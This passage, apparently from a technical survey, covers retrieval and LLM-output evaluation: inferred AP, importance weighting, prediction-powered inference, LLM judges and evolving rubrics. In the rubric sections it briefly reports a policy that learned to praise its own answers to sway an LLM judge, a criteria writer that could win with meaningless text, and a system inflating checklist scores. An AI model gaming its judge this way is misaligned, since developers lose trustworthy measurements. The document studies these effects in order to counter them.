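1. Pick one of the query's relevant documents at random. If the system did not retrieve it, the outcome is 0.
2. Otherwise, let k be its rank, and pick a rank at random from 1 to k.
3. The outcome is 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it is not.

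On average, steps 2 and 3 give the precision at rank k. Step 1 averages these precisions over the relevant documents, which is how AP is defined.

If judges have read only a random sample of the pool, the relevant documents they found are a random sample of the pool's relevant documents, so step 1 still works. The precision at rank k needs an estimate. With probability 1/k, step 2 picks the document at rank k itself, which is known to be relevant. With probability (k−1)/k, it picks one of the documents above, which gives

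$$\mathbb{E}[\text{precision at } k] = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\left(\frac{d}{k-1}\cdot\frac{r}{r+n}\right),$$

where d is the number of documents above rank k that belong to the pool, and r and n are the numbers of those that judges sampled and found relevant and non-relevant. Inferred AP is the average of these estimates over all the relevant documents in the sample, with zero for any that the system missed.

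In one example, a relevant document is at rank 5. Three of the four documents above it are in the pool, and judges sampled two of those three and found one relevant. The expected precision at rank 5 is 1/5 + 4/5 × (3/4 × 1/2), or 0.5.

The last fraction is undefined if the sample contains none of the documents above rank k. Yilmaz and Aslam therefore add a small constant to both r and n, which makes the fraction one half in that case. With complete judgments, inferred AP equals ordinary AP apart from this smoothing.

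They tested the measure on TREC-8 by keeping a random share of the judgments and comparing the results with MAP under all of them.

| Judgments kept | Error, inferred AP | Error, bpref | Kendall's tau, inferred AP | Kendall's tau, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.920 | 0.899 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.843 | 0.807 |

The error columns show root-mean-square error. This measure somewhat favors inferred AP because bpref, which skips unjudged documents, was never meant to reproduce the value of AP. Inferred AP was only slightly better than bpref at ranking systems. Yilmaz and Aslam also drew a new sample whenever the first one contained no relevant document, which in a real evaluation would require collecting more judgments.

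A score estimated from a single sample can still be too high or too low. Kanoulas (2009), in *Building Reliable Test and Training Collections in Information Retrieval*, derived confidence intervals that account for chance both in which relevant documents the sample contains and in which documents ranked above each of them it contains. Across 100 repeated samples from TREC-8, the errors were consistent with the predicted distribution for 90% of the systems.

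### Sampling some parts of the pool more heavily

Under uniform sampling, most of the judged documents are far down the rankings and have little effect on AP. Yilmaz, Kanoulas and Aslam (2008), in *A simple and efficient sampling method for estimating AP and NDCG*, extended the method to samples weighted toward the top of the rankings. The evaluator divides the pool into groups called strata and samples each at its own rate.

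Suppose judges read all 260 documents that any run placed in its top ten and find 60 relevant. They then read a random tenth of the other 1,500 documents in the pool and find four relevant. Each of those four represents ten relevant documents, so the estimated total is 60 + 40 = 100. To estimate precision at a given rank, the evaluator applies the share of relevant documents in each group, or stratum, to the part of the ranking that comes from that stratum.

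The same idea works for nDCG, which divides a system's total credit by that of an ideal ordering. Both totals need an estimate:

- **The system's credit.** For each stratum, take the average credit of the system's judged documents, after the discount for rank, and multiply it by the number of the system's documents in that stratum. Then add up the strata.
- **The ideal ordering.** Estimate how many documents the pool contains at each relevance grade, as in the example above, and compute the credit for a list with the highest grades first.

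Dividing one estimate by the other introduces a bias, which Kanoulas expects to be small.

Stratified sampling also makes use of judgments that would otherwise be discarded. In TREC's 2006 Terabyte track, assessors judged a full pool to depth 50 as well as a random sample, but inferred AP could use only the random sample. The extended version of inferred AP, which handles stratified samples, can use both.

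Kanoulas simulated such a design on TREC-8 by keeping all judgments of the top five documents from each run and an equal number chosen at random, together 12.7% of the pool. The estimated MAP had an error of 0.013 both for systems that had contributed to the pool and for those that had not. Tau was 0.93 for the contributors and 0.87 for the others. Kanoulas concluded that the measure is reliable for unseen systems.

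### Documents outside the pool

That conclusion doesn't extend to novel systems, because the "true" scores in the test were also computed with every document outside the depth-100 pool counted as non-relevant. If an unseen system had found relevant documents that the pool lacked, those documents would have been missing from both the estimate and the "true" score.

In the worked example, one of the four documents above rank 5 was outside the pool, so the formula counted it as nonrelevant. If it is relevant, the expected precision is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Judging every document in the pool would not correct this, because the missing document would still count as nonrelevant. Inferred AP therefore corrects for judging only part of a pool, but not for a pool that lacks the relevant documents a new system finds. A random sample of the AQUAINT pool, for example, would have the same skew toward title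 words as the full pool.

Sampling uniformly from the entire collection would remove the bias, but relevant documents are so rare that judges would find hardly any. A compromise is to give every document some chance of selection, with a higher chance for more promising ones, and then correct for the unequal chances.

### Weighting judgments by their chance of selection

Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005), in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, used such unequal chances before inferred AP existed. With 260 judgments per query on TREC-8, their estimate of MAP had an error of 0.006. Judging the top ten documents from every run, which takes the same number of judgments, gave an error of 0.054. With 40 judgments per query, the errors were 0.020 and 0.072, respectively. The true scores again came from the depth-100 pool. Aslam and Pavlu, in *A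 Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation*, describe this method as very accurate but very complex, and inferred AP as simpler but significantly less accurate.

Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, put the methods of this kind into one general form, the inverse-probability or importance-sampling estimator. For n sampled pairs of a query x and a document y,

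$$\hat U(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i,y_i)\,\frac{P(x_i,y_i\mid S)}{Q(x_i,y_i)}.$$

Here u is the judged relevance, P is the weight the measure gives the document in system S's ranking, and Q is the probability of drawing the query-document pair. For precision at 10 on a single query, P is 1/10 for each of the first ten documents and zero for the rest. If one of those ten has a 1/50 chance of being drawn each time, its judgment has a weight of (1/10)/(1/50) = 5.

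The estimator is right on average because each pair enters the sum with probability Q and its value is then divided by Q. The Qs cancel, so the expected total is the sum of u × P over all pairs, which is the score under complete judgments. A document with Q = 0 can never enter the sum, so the coverage condition requires Q to be above zero for every relevant document that the new system's score depends on. Ordinary pooling breaks this condition because documents outside the pool have no chance of selection.

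If coverage holds, evaluators can reuse old judgments to score a new system without bias. Schnabel and colleagues also chose Q to make comparisons between systems as precise as possible. This generally required at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling rules.

### Reweighting the outputs of an older policy

The formula carries over directly to AI outputs. Let π₀ be the policy that wrote the judged outputs, π the new policy, and z the judgment of each output. Then

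$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose the old policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, while the new policy gives each answer half the time. Judges accept A 40% of the time and B every time. The old policy's success rate is 0.46. The estimate for the new policy counts each A 0.56 times and each B five times, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0.70, the correct rate.

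If the new policy also gives an answer C that the old one never gave, the formula leaves C out. Language models formally satisfy the coverage condition because they give every text a positive probability. In practice a positive probability is not enough, and common sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can break even the formal condition.

The probability of a long output is a product over its tokens, and so is the weight. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to produce each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely at each token, the weight is about 0.000035. A few outputs can then determine the whole estimate.

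Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a limit on precision that no adjustment of the weights can overcome. Take any group of outputs that makes up a share α of what the new policy writes and a share β of what the old one wrote. The standard error of the estimate is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

where σ is the noise in a single judgment. If the new policy writes in a certain style 90% of the time and the old one did so once in 10,000 outputs, then even 5,000 judged outputs give a standard error of at least 1.27σ. This is unsurprising, because the expected number of judged outputs in that style is only one half.

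Landesberg and Narayan tested the approach on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model told to be unhelpful. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people. "Calibrated" below means that they used a sample of GPT-5 scores to convert the cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's scale. Where they used fresh responses, the conversion also took response length into account.

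| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses, calibrated scores, original weights | 38% | 0.160 |
| Old responses, calibrated scores, smoothed weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Fresh responses, raw judge scores | 91% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated scores | 94% | 0.026 |

Reweighting ranked the policies no better than guessing, which would order half the pairs correctly. With the original weights, the 4,961 old responses were only as informative as about 20 to 35 equally weighted ones for the three policies that really differed. Even for the copy with a new seed, whose weights should all have been 1, the equivalent number was 26% of the total instead of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan take this as a sign that the recorded probabilities were unreliable.

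Smoothing made the weights nearly equal, so the estimate for each new policy was probably close to the old policy's own score. That would explain why the method had such a small error but still failed to rank the policies, since the error figures leave out the unhelpful model and the other policies were similar in quality. Nearly equal weights also limited what reweighting could contribute when Ackermann and colleagues used it to retrain reward models.

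Sampling fresh responses from the new policy solved most of the problem, even with raw scores. Calibration mainly improved the estimated levels rather than the ranking. The ranking test was fairly easy because four of the ten pairs involved the unhelpful model, which was much worse than the rest.

### Measuring the bias on a few queries

Judging a language model's new outputs takes much more effort than generating them. Retrieval researchers had a similar problem when a new system arrived after the judging had ended. Webber and Park (2009), in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, proposed measuring the bias against the new system on a few queries and using it to correct the system's scores on the others.

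A leave-out test can also estimate the bias, but only by assuming that the new system resembles the existing ones, an assumption Webber and Park call problematic. They instead have assessors fully judge the results of all the systems, new and old, on a common set of queries. Suppose the new system scores 0.30 on those queries under the original pooling rule and 0.36 after assessors judge its own results. The measured bias is −0.06, so if the system scores 0.28 on the remaining queries, its adjusted score is 0.34.

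In resampling experiments on TREC collections, this adjustment markedly reduced the error even with relatively few common queries, and more common queries reduced it further. The adjustment corrects only the average, so it can't identify which of the remaining queries have scores biased by the old pool.

Later corrections were meant to avoid the extra judging. *The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* estimates the bias in precision from how often existing runs add new relevant documents to a pool, and reports the most accurate estimates to date on 15 test collections. But because these frequencies come from existing runs, the correction would still be too small for a system that finds far more new documents than any of them.

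### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar correction to automatic scores. For AI outputs it works as follows:

1. Sample many outputs from the new policy and score them all automatically.
2. Have people judge a random subset of the same policy's outputs.
3. On that subset, subtract the average automatic score from the average human score.
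4. Add the difference to the average automatic score over all the outputs.

With f for the automatic score and h for the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j).$$

Suppose an automatic evaluator's scores average 0.70 on 5,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200 of them, its scores average 0.72 and human scores average 0.64. The evaluator's average on the sample is 0.08 too high, so the estimated average human score for all 5,000 outputs is 0.70 − 0.08, or 0.62.

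The estimate is lower than the people's average of 0.64 because the evaluator scored the 200 outputs slightly higher than the full set. That suggests the sample was slightly better than average by chance, and the calculation adjusts for this.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for right-or-wrong marks this estimate is unbiased however bad the evaluator is. The evaluator's systematic error appears in both terms and cancels on average. Coverage is no longer a problem, since the judged outputs come from the new policy and each was equally likely to be selected. The estimate also doesn't require knowing the probability of any output under any policy.

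A bad evaluator makes the estimate noisier, not biased. If the human-judged outputs are separate from the rest, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-f)}{n},$$

which is also close enough for the example. Suppose all marks are 0 or 1, and the evaluator disagrees with people on 16% of outputs. The standard error is then about 0.028, compared with 0.034 for the 200 human judgments alone. Matching that precision without the evaluator would take almost 300 human judgments. If the disagreement rises to 30%, the standard error is about 0.04, so the evaluator's scores do more harm than good.

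A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the automatic scores a weight λ. In the example, the estimate becomes

$$0.64 + \lambda\,(0.70 - 0.72).$$

The estimate equals the original 0.62 when λ = 1 and the human average when λ = 0. It is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, and people usually choose the λ that minimizes its variance. When the evaluator is nearly useless, the best λ is close to zero.

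A reward model's raw score has no fixed scale, so the developer would first need to convert it, for example to the predicted chance that a response beats a fixed reference answer. The developer could then ask people to make the same comparisons. The correction would make the estimate reflect those people's preferences, including any dislike of unfamiliar writing.

### How much human judging the correction saves

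Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the correction to search, estimating precision at 4 on a public set of shopping queries. Human judgments for 30 queries gave a standard error of 4.45, and adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments for 60,000 queries lowered it to 3.50. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, getting the same reduction from human judgments alone would take about 18 more queries. The automatic judgments cost $946, though Divekar found that 3,000 queries gave an estimate nearly as precise as 60,000 did. Once the automatic average is precise, almost all the remaining error comes from the small human sample, and more automatic scores can't reduce it.

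Divekar also reports a test on a working search system. With 100 human labels and 8,400 automatic judgments, the method ranked two new versions above the existing one, and a live experiment on customers confirmed the order. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The uncorrected automatic scores were too high for all three versions and did not distinguish between them. One correct ranking of three systems is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

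The correction is still needed when an automatic judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran significance tests on raw judge scores in simulations. For many common measures of agreement, false positives were most frequent when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one system shows up as a statistically significant difference. Arawjo built corrected versions of nine standard tests to deal with this.

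Arawjo recommends using automatic scores only if the squared correlation between the judge and people is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The two cases above fit this rule, with a squared correlation of 0.42 when the evaluator disagrees with people on 16% of outputs and 0.10 when it disagrees on 30%. Arawjo's software also does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

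### Reusing one policy's correction for another

Judging 200 outputs from every new policy is expensive, so a developer might measure the evaluator's errors once and apply the same correction to later policies. This brings back the original problem, because the evaluator may make different errors on outputs unlike the ones people judged.

The usual way to share a correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula from epidemiology, where it adjusts disease counts for errors in a medical test:

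$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here p̂ is the share of outputs the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of good outputs it accepts and q₀ is the share of bad outputs it rejects. If the evaluator in the first case accepts 94% of good outputs and rejects 67% of bad ones, the formula gives 0.61, close to the earlier 0.62. The formula assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same for every policy. When the judge is weak, the formula's denominator is near zero, which magnifies the error from any violation of that assumption.

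*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on benchmark questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology (true lead +0.048) | Mathematics (true lead +0.003) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.046 |
| One Rogan-Gladen correction for both models | −0.330 | −0.089 |
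| PPI++ with labels for each model's own answers | +0.149 | −0.009 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.493 to −0.194, far from the true value. The judge was far less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Its value of q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still wrongly showed a significant difference between the models.

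In biology, using labels for each model's own answers gave an estimate with the right sign, but it was about three times too large and its interval also excluded the true value. A second judge gave a similar overestimate of +0.137. PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled answers when a judge is this poor, so the likely cause is that both estimates used the same unlucky set of labeled questions, which can happen even with an unbiased method.

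Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing a correction on each new policy before reusing it. The evaluator obtains 50 to 200 reference judgments for the policy and tests whether the average remaining error is zero. In their experiment, the correction learned on the original Llama model passed for the copy, the changed prompt and the larger model. It overestimated the unhelpful model's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although that model was still correctly ranked last. A small sample can miss moderate errors. With 50 right-or-wrong judgments and 16% disagreement, the standard error of the measured bias would be about 0.055, so a bias of 0.08 would often go unnoticed.

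Even a correction estimated from the policy's own outputs applies only to outputs chosen in the same way. If the developer in the first example uses best-of-16 with the same evaluator, the selected outputs will tend to be ones the evaluator overrates, and subtracting 0.08 will no longer be enough. The 200 human judgments would have to come from the selected outputs. Training against the evaluator has the same effect, because the policy being scored is no longer the one whose outputs people judged.

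## Judging new outputs as they arrive

Pool bias exists because nobody has judged what a new system returns. Having people judge every new output is too expensive, but an automatic judge can do it cheaply. The score then depends on the judge's errors instead of the gaps in the pool.

### Classifiers trained on the pool

In 2007, Buttcher and colleagues trained a classifier on the word frequencies of the judged documents and had it label the rest. The completed judgments gave more accurate evaluations than bpref and other remedies, especially when the judged set was large but strongly biased against some systems.

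A reward model does the same job, learning from judged outputs and then scoring unjudged ones. Both can also learn the pool's skew. Most of the relevant documents in the AQUAINT pool contain title words, so a word-based classifier trained on that pool would probably reject relevant documents that lack them.

*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* describes a modern version, which adapts a separate copy of a document-ranking language model to each topic. In tests, the classifiers learned from documents returned by a random selection of runs and labeled the documents returned only by the other runs. With three or four runs selected and enough judgments per topic, the resulting ranking of systems correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking from all the human judgments. With at least a fifth of the runs, the correlation was above 0.99.

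The runs were chosen at random, so the missing documents resemble the judged ones, which makes this test easier than one with a novel system. The method also needs about 128 judgments per topic, so preference data with two responses per prompt can't support a separate classifier for each prompt.

### An LLM judge for every new document

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge new outputs instead of training a classifier. They work at the bank JPMorganChase, which wanted to choose a search system for financial news.

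1. Take the top 100 documents from each system for each query, and merge them into a pool.
2. Have GPT-4.1 grade each document as not relevant, partially relevant or fully relevant.
3. When a new system arrives, grade only the documents that the pool lacks.
4. Score every system, old and new, with the shared judgments.

They tested this on four datasets with 11 systems: BM25 alone, five dense-retrieval embedding models alone, and each of those models combined with BM25. Grading each system's documents separately would have taken 1,907,400 judgments, while grading the shared pools took 650,421.

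They also ran a leave-out test on one family at a time, counting BM25 as a sixth family.

| Dataset | Judgments reused | Pairs of systems that swapped order in the leave-out test | Largest loss in nDCG | Spearman correlation with human-based ranking (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (financial questions) | 65% | 8 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| TREC-COVID | 66% | 10 | 0.055 | 0.69 |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 0 | 0.008 | 0.95 |
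| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 67% | 1 | 0.012 | 0.91 |

Classical pooling therefore caused 19 ranking errors, and judging the new documents removed all of them. Nelson and colleagues seem to have counted the errors against GPT-4.1's own complete judgments, so adding the missing judgments was certain to restore the order. The size of the pool bias is more informative. Only 19 comparisons came out differently, out of a possible 1,320 (six removals on four datasets, with 55 pairs of systems each time).

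The judge's disagreements with people were more common. Its nDCG ranking put 29 of the 220 pairs of systems in a different order from the human labels. Nelson and colleagues count 27 disagreements in their text and attribute 20 of them to noise, because resampling the queries often reversed the human ordering too. Noise could explain those 20, but that doesn't show the judge ordered those pairs correctly.

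The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Three of the datasets have only one to three labeled relevant documents per query, much like MS MARCO. TREC-COVID, where the judge agreed with people least, has about 1,300 judgments per query. But *BEIR* found that TREC-COVID's original judgments undervalued a dense retrieval model, and ten of the 11 systems use embeddings, so some of the disagreement may come from bias in the original judgment pool.

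A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 27% of the TREC-COVID documents differently from GPT-4.1, but the two judges' rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.89. The two models agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 agreed with people. They may both have been right about documents that people never judged, or they may share a bias.

At the bank, the team compared 62 configurations over four weeks with 766,350 judgments, for about $800. It reused about 80% of the judgments because the configurations returned many of the same documents. A search engine that returned very different documents would need more new judgments, and a language model that writes long answers would need a new judgment for nearly every output. But at roughly a tenth of a cent each, judging several thousand short outputs would cost only several dollars.

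### Judge bias in place of pool bias

Automatic judges are especially problematic when they fill only the gaps in human judgments. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, using 28 runs from a TREC conversational search task. They removed the judgments that only one run had contributed, had GPT-3.5 replace them, and compared the run's new rank with its rank under human judgments. Runs moved further in the ranking when more of their top ten documents lacked human judgments.

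The cause was probably that GPT-3.5 graded more leniently than people did. It gave the top grade to 222 of about 900 test documents, while people gave that grade to 23. A Llama 3 judge showed no such pattern, though the paper describes that judge inconsistently. GPT-3.5 is now old, but the same mechanism applies to any judge that is stricter or more lenient than the original assessors.

Suppose people haven't judged 40% of a new system's documents. They accept 50% of the documents they have judged and would accept 40% of the rest. People have judged all of an older system's documents, and it scores 0.48. The LLM judge accepts 20 percentage points more documents than people do.

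| | New system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Unjudged documents count as bad | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| LLM judges only the unjudged documents | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LLM judges everything | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Using the LLM only to fill gaps in the human judgments gives the new system an unfair advantage. Having it judge everything makes both systems' scores too high but keeps them in the right order. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore advise re-judging the whole pool with one judge, which is in effect what Nelson and colleagues did. When GPT-3.5 judged the whole conversational pool, the Kendall's tau between its ranking of the runs and the human ranking was 0.93 for nDCG and 0.82 for precision at 10.

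This works only if the judge is equally lenient with both systems. If its errors raised the new system's acceptance rate by 25 percentage points and the rival's by 15, the scores would be 0.71 and 0.63, and the order would be wrong again.

Some evidence suggests that language models inflate grades fairly evenly across systems. For *NORMASTCU* (2026), Fernandes, Castro and colleagues had three language models grade Brazilian legal documents that four experts had also graded. The models' grades were generally too high, with an average error of 0.46 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2. Yet when used to rank 15 search systems, these grades often produced almost the same order as the experts' grades, with a tau above 0.90 for nDCG and mean reciprocal rank. Rankings by precision and recall were less reliable.

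Other evidence links LLM judges' generosity to features that differ between systems. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two TREC collections. When the judges had to mark passages as relevant or not, they overrated 19% to 45% of them and underrated 2% to 11%. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its grade, and lengthening a passage tended to raise a low grade. Yu and colleagues also cite Alaofi and colleagues' finding that LLM judges overrate irrelevant passages that contain the query's words. A judge with this bias would favor word-matching systems, which would bring back the skew that researchers found in the AQUAINT pool.

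A developer can't easily filter out these errors, because the judges were about as confident when wrong as when right. Larger models may make fewer errors, but Yu and colleagues did not test any.

Judges can also favor systems that resemble them, since a search engine may rank documents with the same language model that later grades its results. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz reordered the results of existing systems by the grades of an LLM judge called UMBRELA. People agreed that the reordering improved the results, but UMBRELA's scores for the altered systems were biased. Its ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking for ordinary systems, but only 0.63 with the altered systems and 0.38 among the top ten.

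Testing a judge on current systems can therefore be misleading about how well it will judge future ones, because the tested systems act as a pool and a novel system is outside it.

Adding judgments reduces pool bias but not judge bias, since a judge that overrates long passages will keep overrating them however many it judges. Like a reward model's errors, a judge's errors can make scores too high or too low, but people can measure them by judging a small sample of the new system's results.

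### Fresh preferences on the current policy

Developers can apply the same idea to reward models by collecting new preferences while they train a policy:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy, and have people or an LLM compare them.
2. Add the comparisons to the old ones, and retrain the reward model.
3. Train the policy a limited distance with the new reward model, then repeat.

Razin and colleagues found that a reward model judged a policy more accurately after training on that policy's responses, which suggests that judging new outputs as they arrive should help. Their half-and-half mixture also succeeded, which is a reason to keep the old comparisons. New comparisons also provide information about outputs that the first policy almost never produced, which reweighting old comparisons can't do.

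Some comparisons should pair a current output with one from an earlier policy, because pairs from a single policy can't show whether the reward model overrates that policy as a whole.

Repeatedly collecting judgments corrects overrated outputs better than underrated ones. Training makes overrated outputs more common, so judges soon see them. But suppose one output in 100 is excellent, the reward model scores these outputs low, and training makes them a hundred times rarer. A batch of 1,000 samples would contain about ten of them before training, but afterward only about one batch in ten would contain any. Judges would then be unlikely to see the outputs they need to correct the error. Adding outputs from other models or from people would help, as manual runs did in TREC-8.

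### Checklists that change during training

Checklists, or rubrics, can also supply the reward during training. An LLM judge marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where g_k(y) is the mark for criterion k and w_k is its weight. Faults have negative weights. If an answer meets criteria worth 5 and 3 but misses one worth 2, it scores 0.8.

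A fixed checklist can't reward merits or penalize faults that its writers didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier case in which a policy learned to praise its own answers, for example by calling its advice the most relevant. No criterion penalized this praise, and it often persuaded the judge.

Their method adds criteria throughout training. At each step, it samples eight answers to a prompt from the current policy and eight from a comparison policy, which is either the starting policy or the one from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares pairs of these answers, lists the differences that the checklist doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

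Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct this way. The first two columns below show scores on held-out prompts with only human-written criteria, so the added criteria can't inflate them directly. The remaining columns show win rates on LLM-judged benchmarks.

| Reward during training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
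| No training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written checklist | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from the starting policy's answers alone | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, current and starting policy | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, current and previous policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The largest gain over the human-written checklist is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but only 2.4 points after the adjustment for length, so much of it probably comes from longer answers. On the human-written criteria, the gains are about two points, and most of that gain remains when the new criteria come only from the starting policy's answers. The current policy's answers therefore added little by that measure, though they helped more on Arena-Hard.

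The LLM that writes the criteria can also make mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues describe a question about testing for carbon dioxide whose checklist gives credit only for mentioning that limewater turns milky. They suggest also giving credit for saying that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulfur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so that criterion would reward a false statement.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations, using checklists that change during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question from search results. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest reports and adds criteria for newly found facts and for faults such as copying sources word for word. The method then drops added criteria on which every report gets the same mark,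 and keeps those on which the marks vary most.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points on four benchmarks, but the changing criteria account for only a small part of the gain. Without them, the average score was up to two points lower, although the gap widened as training went on. Information from outside the policy's answers also helped. In a shorter experiment with fixed checklists, criteria based on search results gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without searching.

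Checklists that change can still have a form of pool bias. The instructions to o3-mini require every criterion to be based on one of the two answers, so the checklist can't include a merit that no sampled answer has. Shao and colleagues partly avoid this by starting from search results.

Several methods also train the model that writes the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates this model at every training step because strict criteria can give an early policy uniformly low scores, from which the policy learns little. *EvoLM* (2026) uses no human preference labels or known answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares its method with *EvoLM* and two similar ones.

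*ARCO* (2026), a method for AI agents, illustrates a risk of training both models together. It penalizes the criteria-writing model for drifting from its original wording, because otherwise the model could do well on its training objective by writing meaningless text. The penalty keeps the criteria readable, but it can't ensure people would agree with them.

### When a system knows the checklist

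A checklist becomes less useful as a test once a system can optimize for it. Dietz and colleagues measured how much a system can gain by doing so, using 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task. For each request, people working without a language model had written about 10 to 20 questions that a good report should answer. An LLM judge checked how many of these questions each report answered.

Their system, Crucible, normally guesses which questions matter and looks for sentences that answer them. When they gave it the real questions, the share its reports answered rose by 44% to 59%. When they also let it discard sentences that failed the judge's own tests, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure, including how well the citations supported the text.

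Dietz and colleagues do not believe that the reports improved that much. They compared a report written with the inside knowledge to another on the same topic, and could not agree on which had more relevant facts. One of them did find the citations in the first report more trustworthy, so part of the gain may be real.

A system can also benefit without a leak. Crucible guessed some of the real questions by itself, and such guesses should be right more often when a language model wrote the checklist. A policy trained on LLM-written criteria could therefore do well on an LLM-written benchmark partly because the two sets of criteria are similar. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping checklists secret and running evaluations on platforms where developers can't see them.

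### Comparing scores from different versions

When a judged set grows, old and new scores may no longer be comparable. Precision at 10 remains comparable because it depends only on a system's top ten documents and their grades. Recall, average precision and nDCG also depend on which other relevant documents the pool contains.

Suppose system A finds both known relevant documents for one query and one of four for another, so its average recall is 0.63. System B finds one of the two and two of the four, for an average of 0.50. A third system then adds four relevant documents to the pool for the first query. A's average falls to 0.29 and B's to 0.33, so B now leads, although neither system has changed.

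Nelson and colleagues checked how often this happens to nDCG by adding their 11 systems in 500 random orders. At least one pair of systems swapped places in 54% of the orders on FiQA, 1.4% on FinRAGBench-V, and none on the other two datasets. Every pair that swapped differed by less than 0.001 in the end, so the growing pool was a minor problem for these fairly similar systems.

Changing the judge or the checklist can affect scores much more. An early answer that meets four of five equally weighted criteria scores 0.8. If the checklist grows to ten criteria and a better answer meets seven, it scores 0.7, and the policy seems to have gotten worse. Retraining a reward model can cause the same problem, because the new model may use a different scale.

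The simplest remedy is to store the outputs of earlier policies and rescore all of them whenever the judge or the checklist changes. This costs little with an automatic judge, as long as the same version is still available for every output. Nelson and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4.1 throughout, and suggest re-judging a sample if the provider replaces that version.

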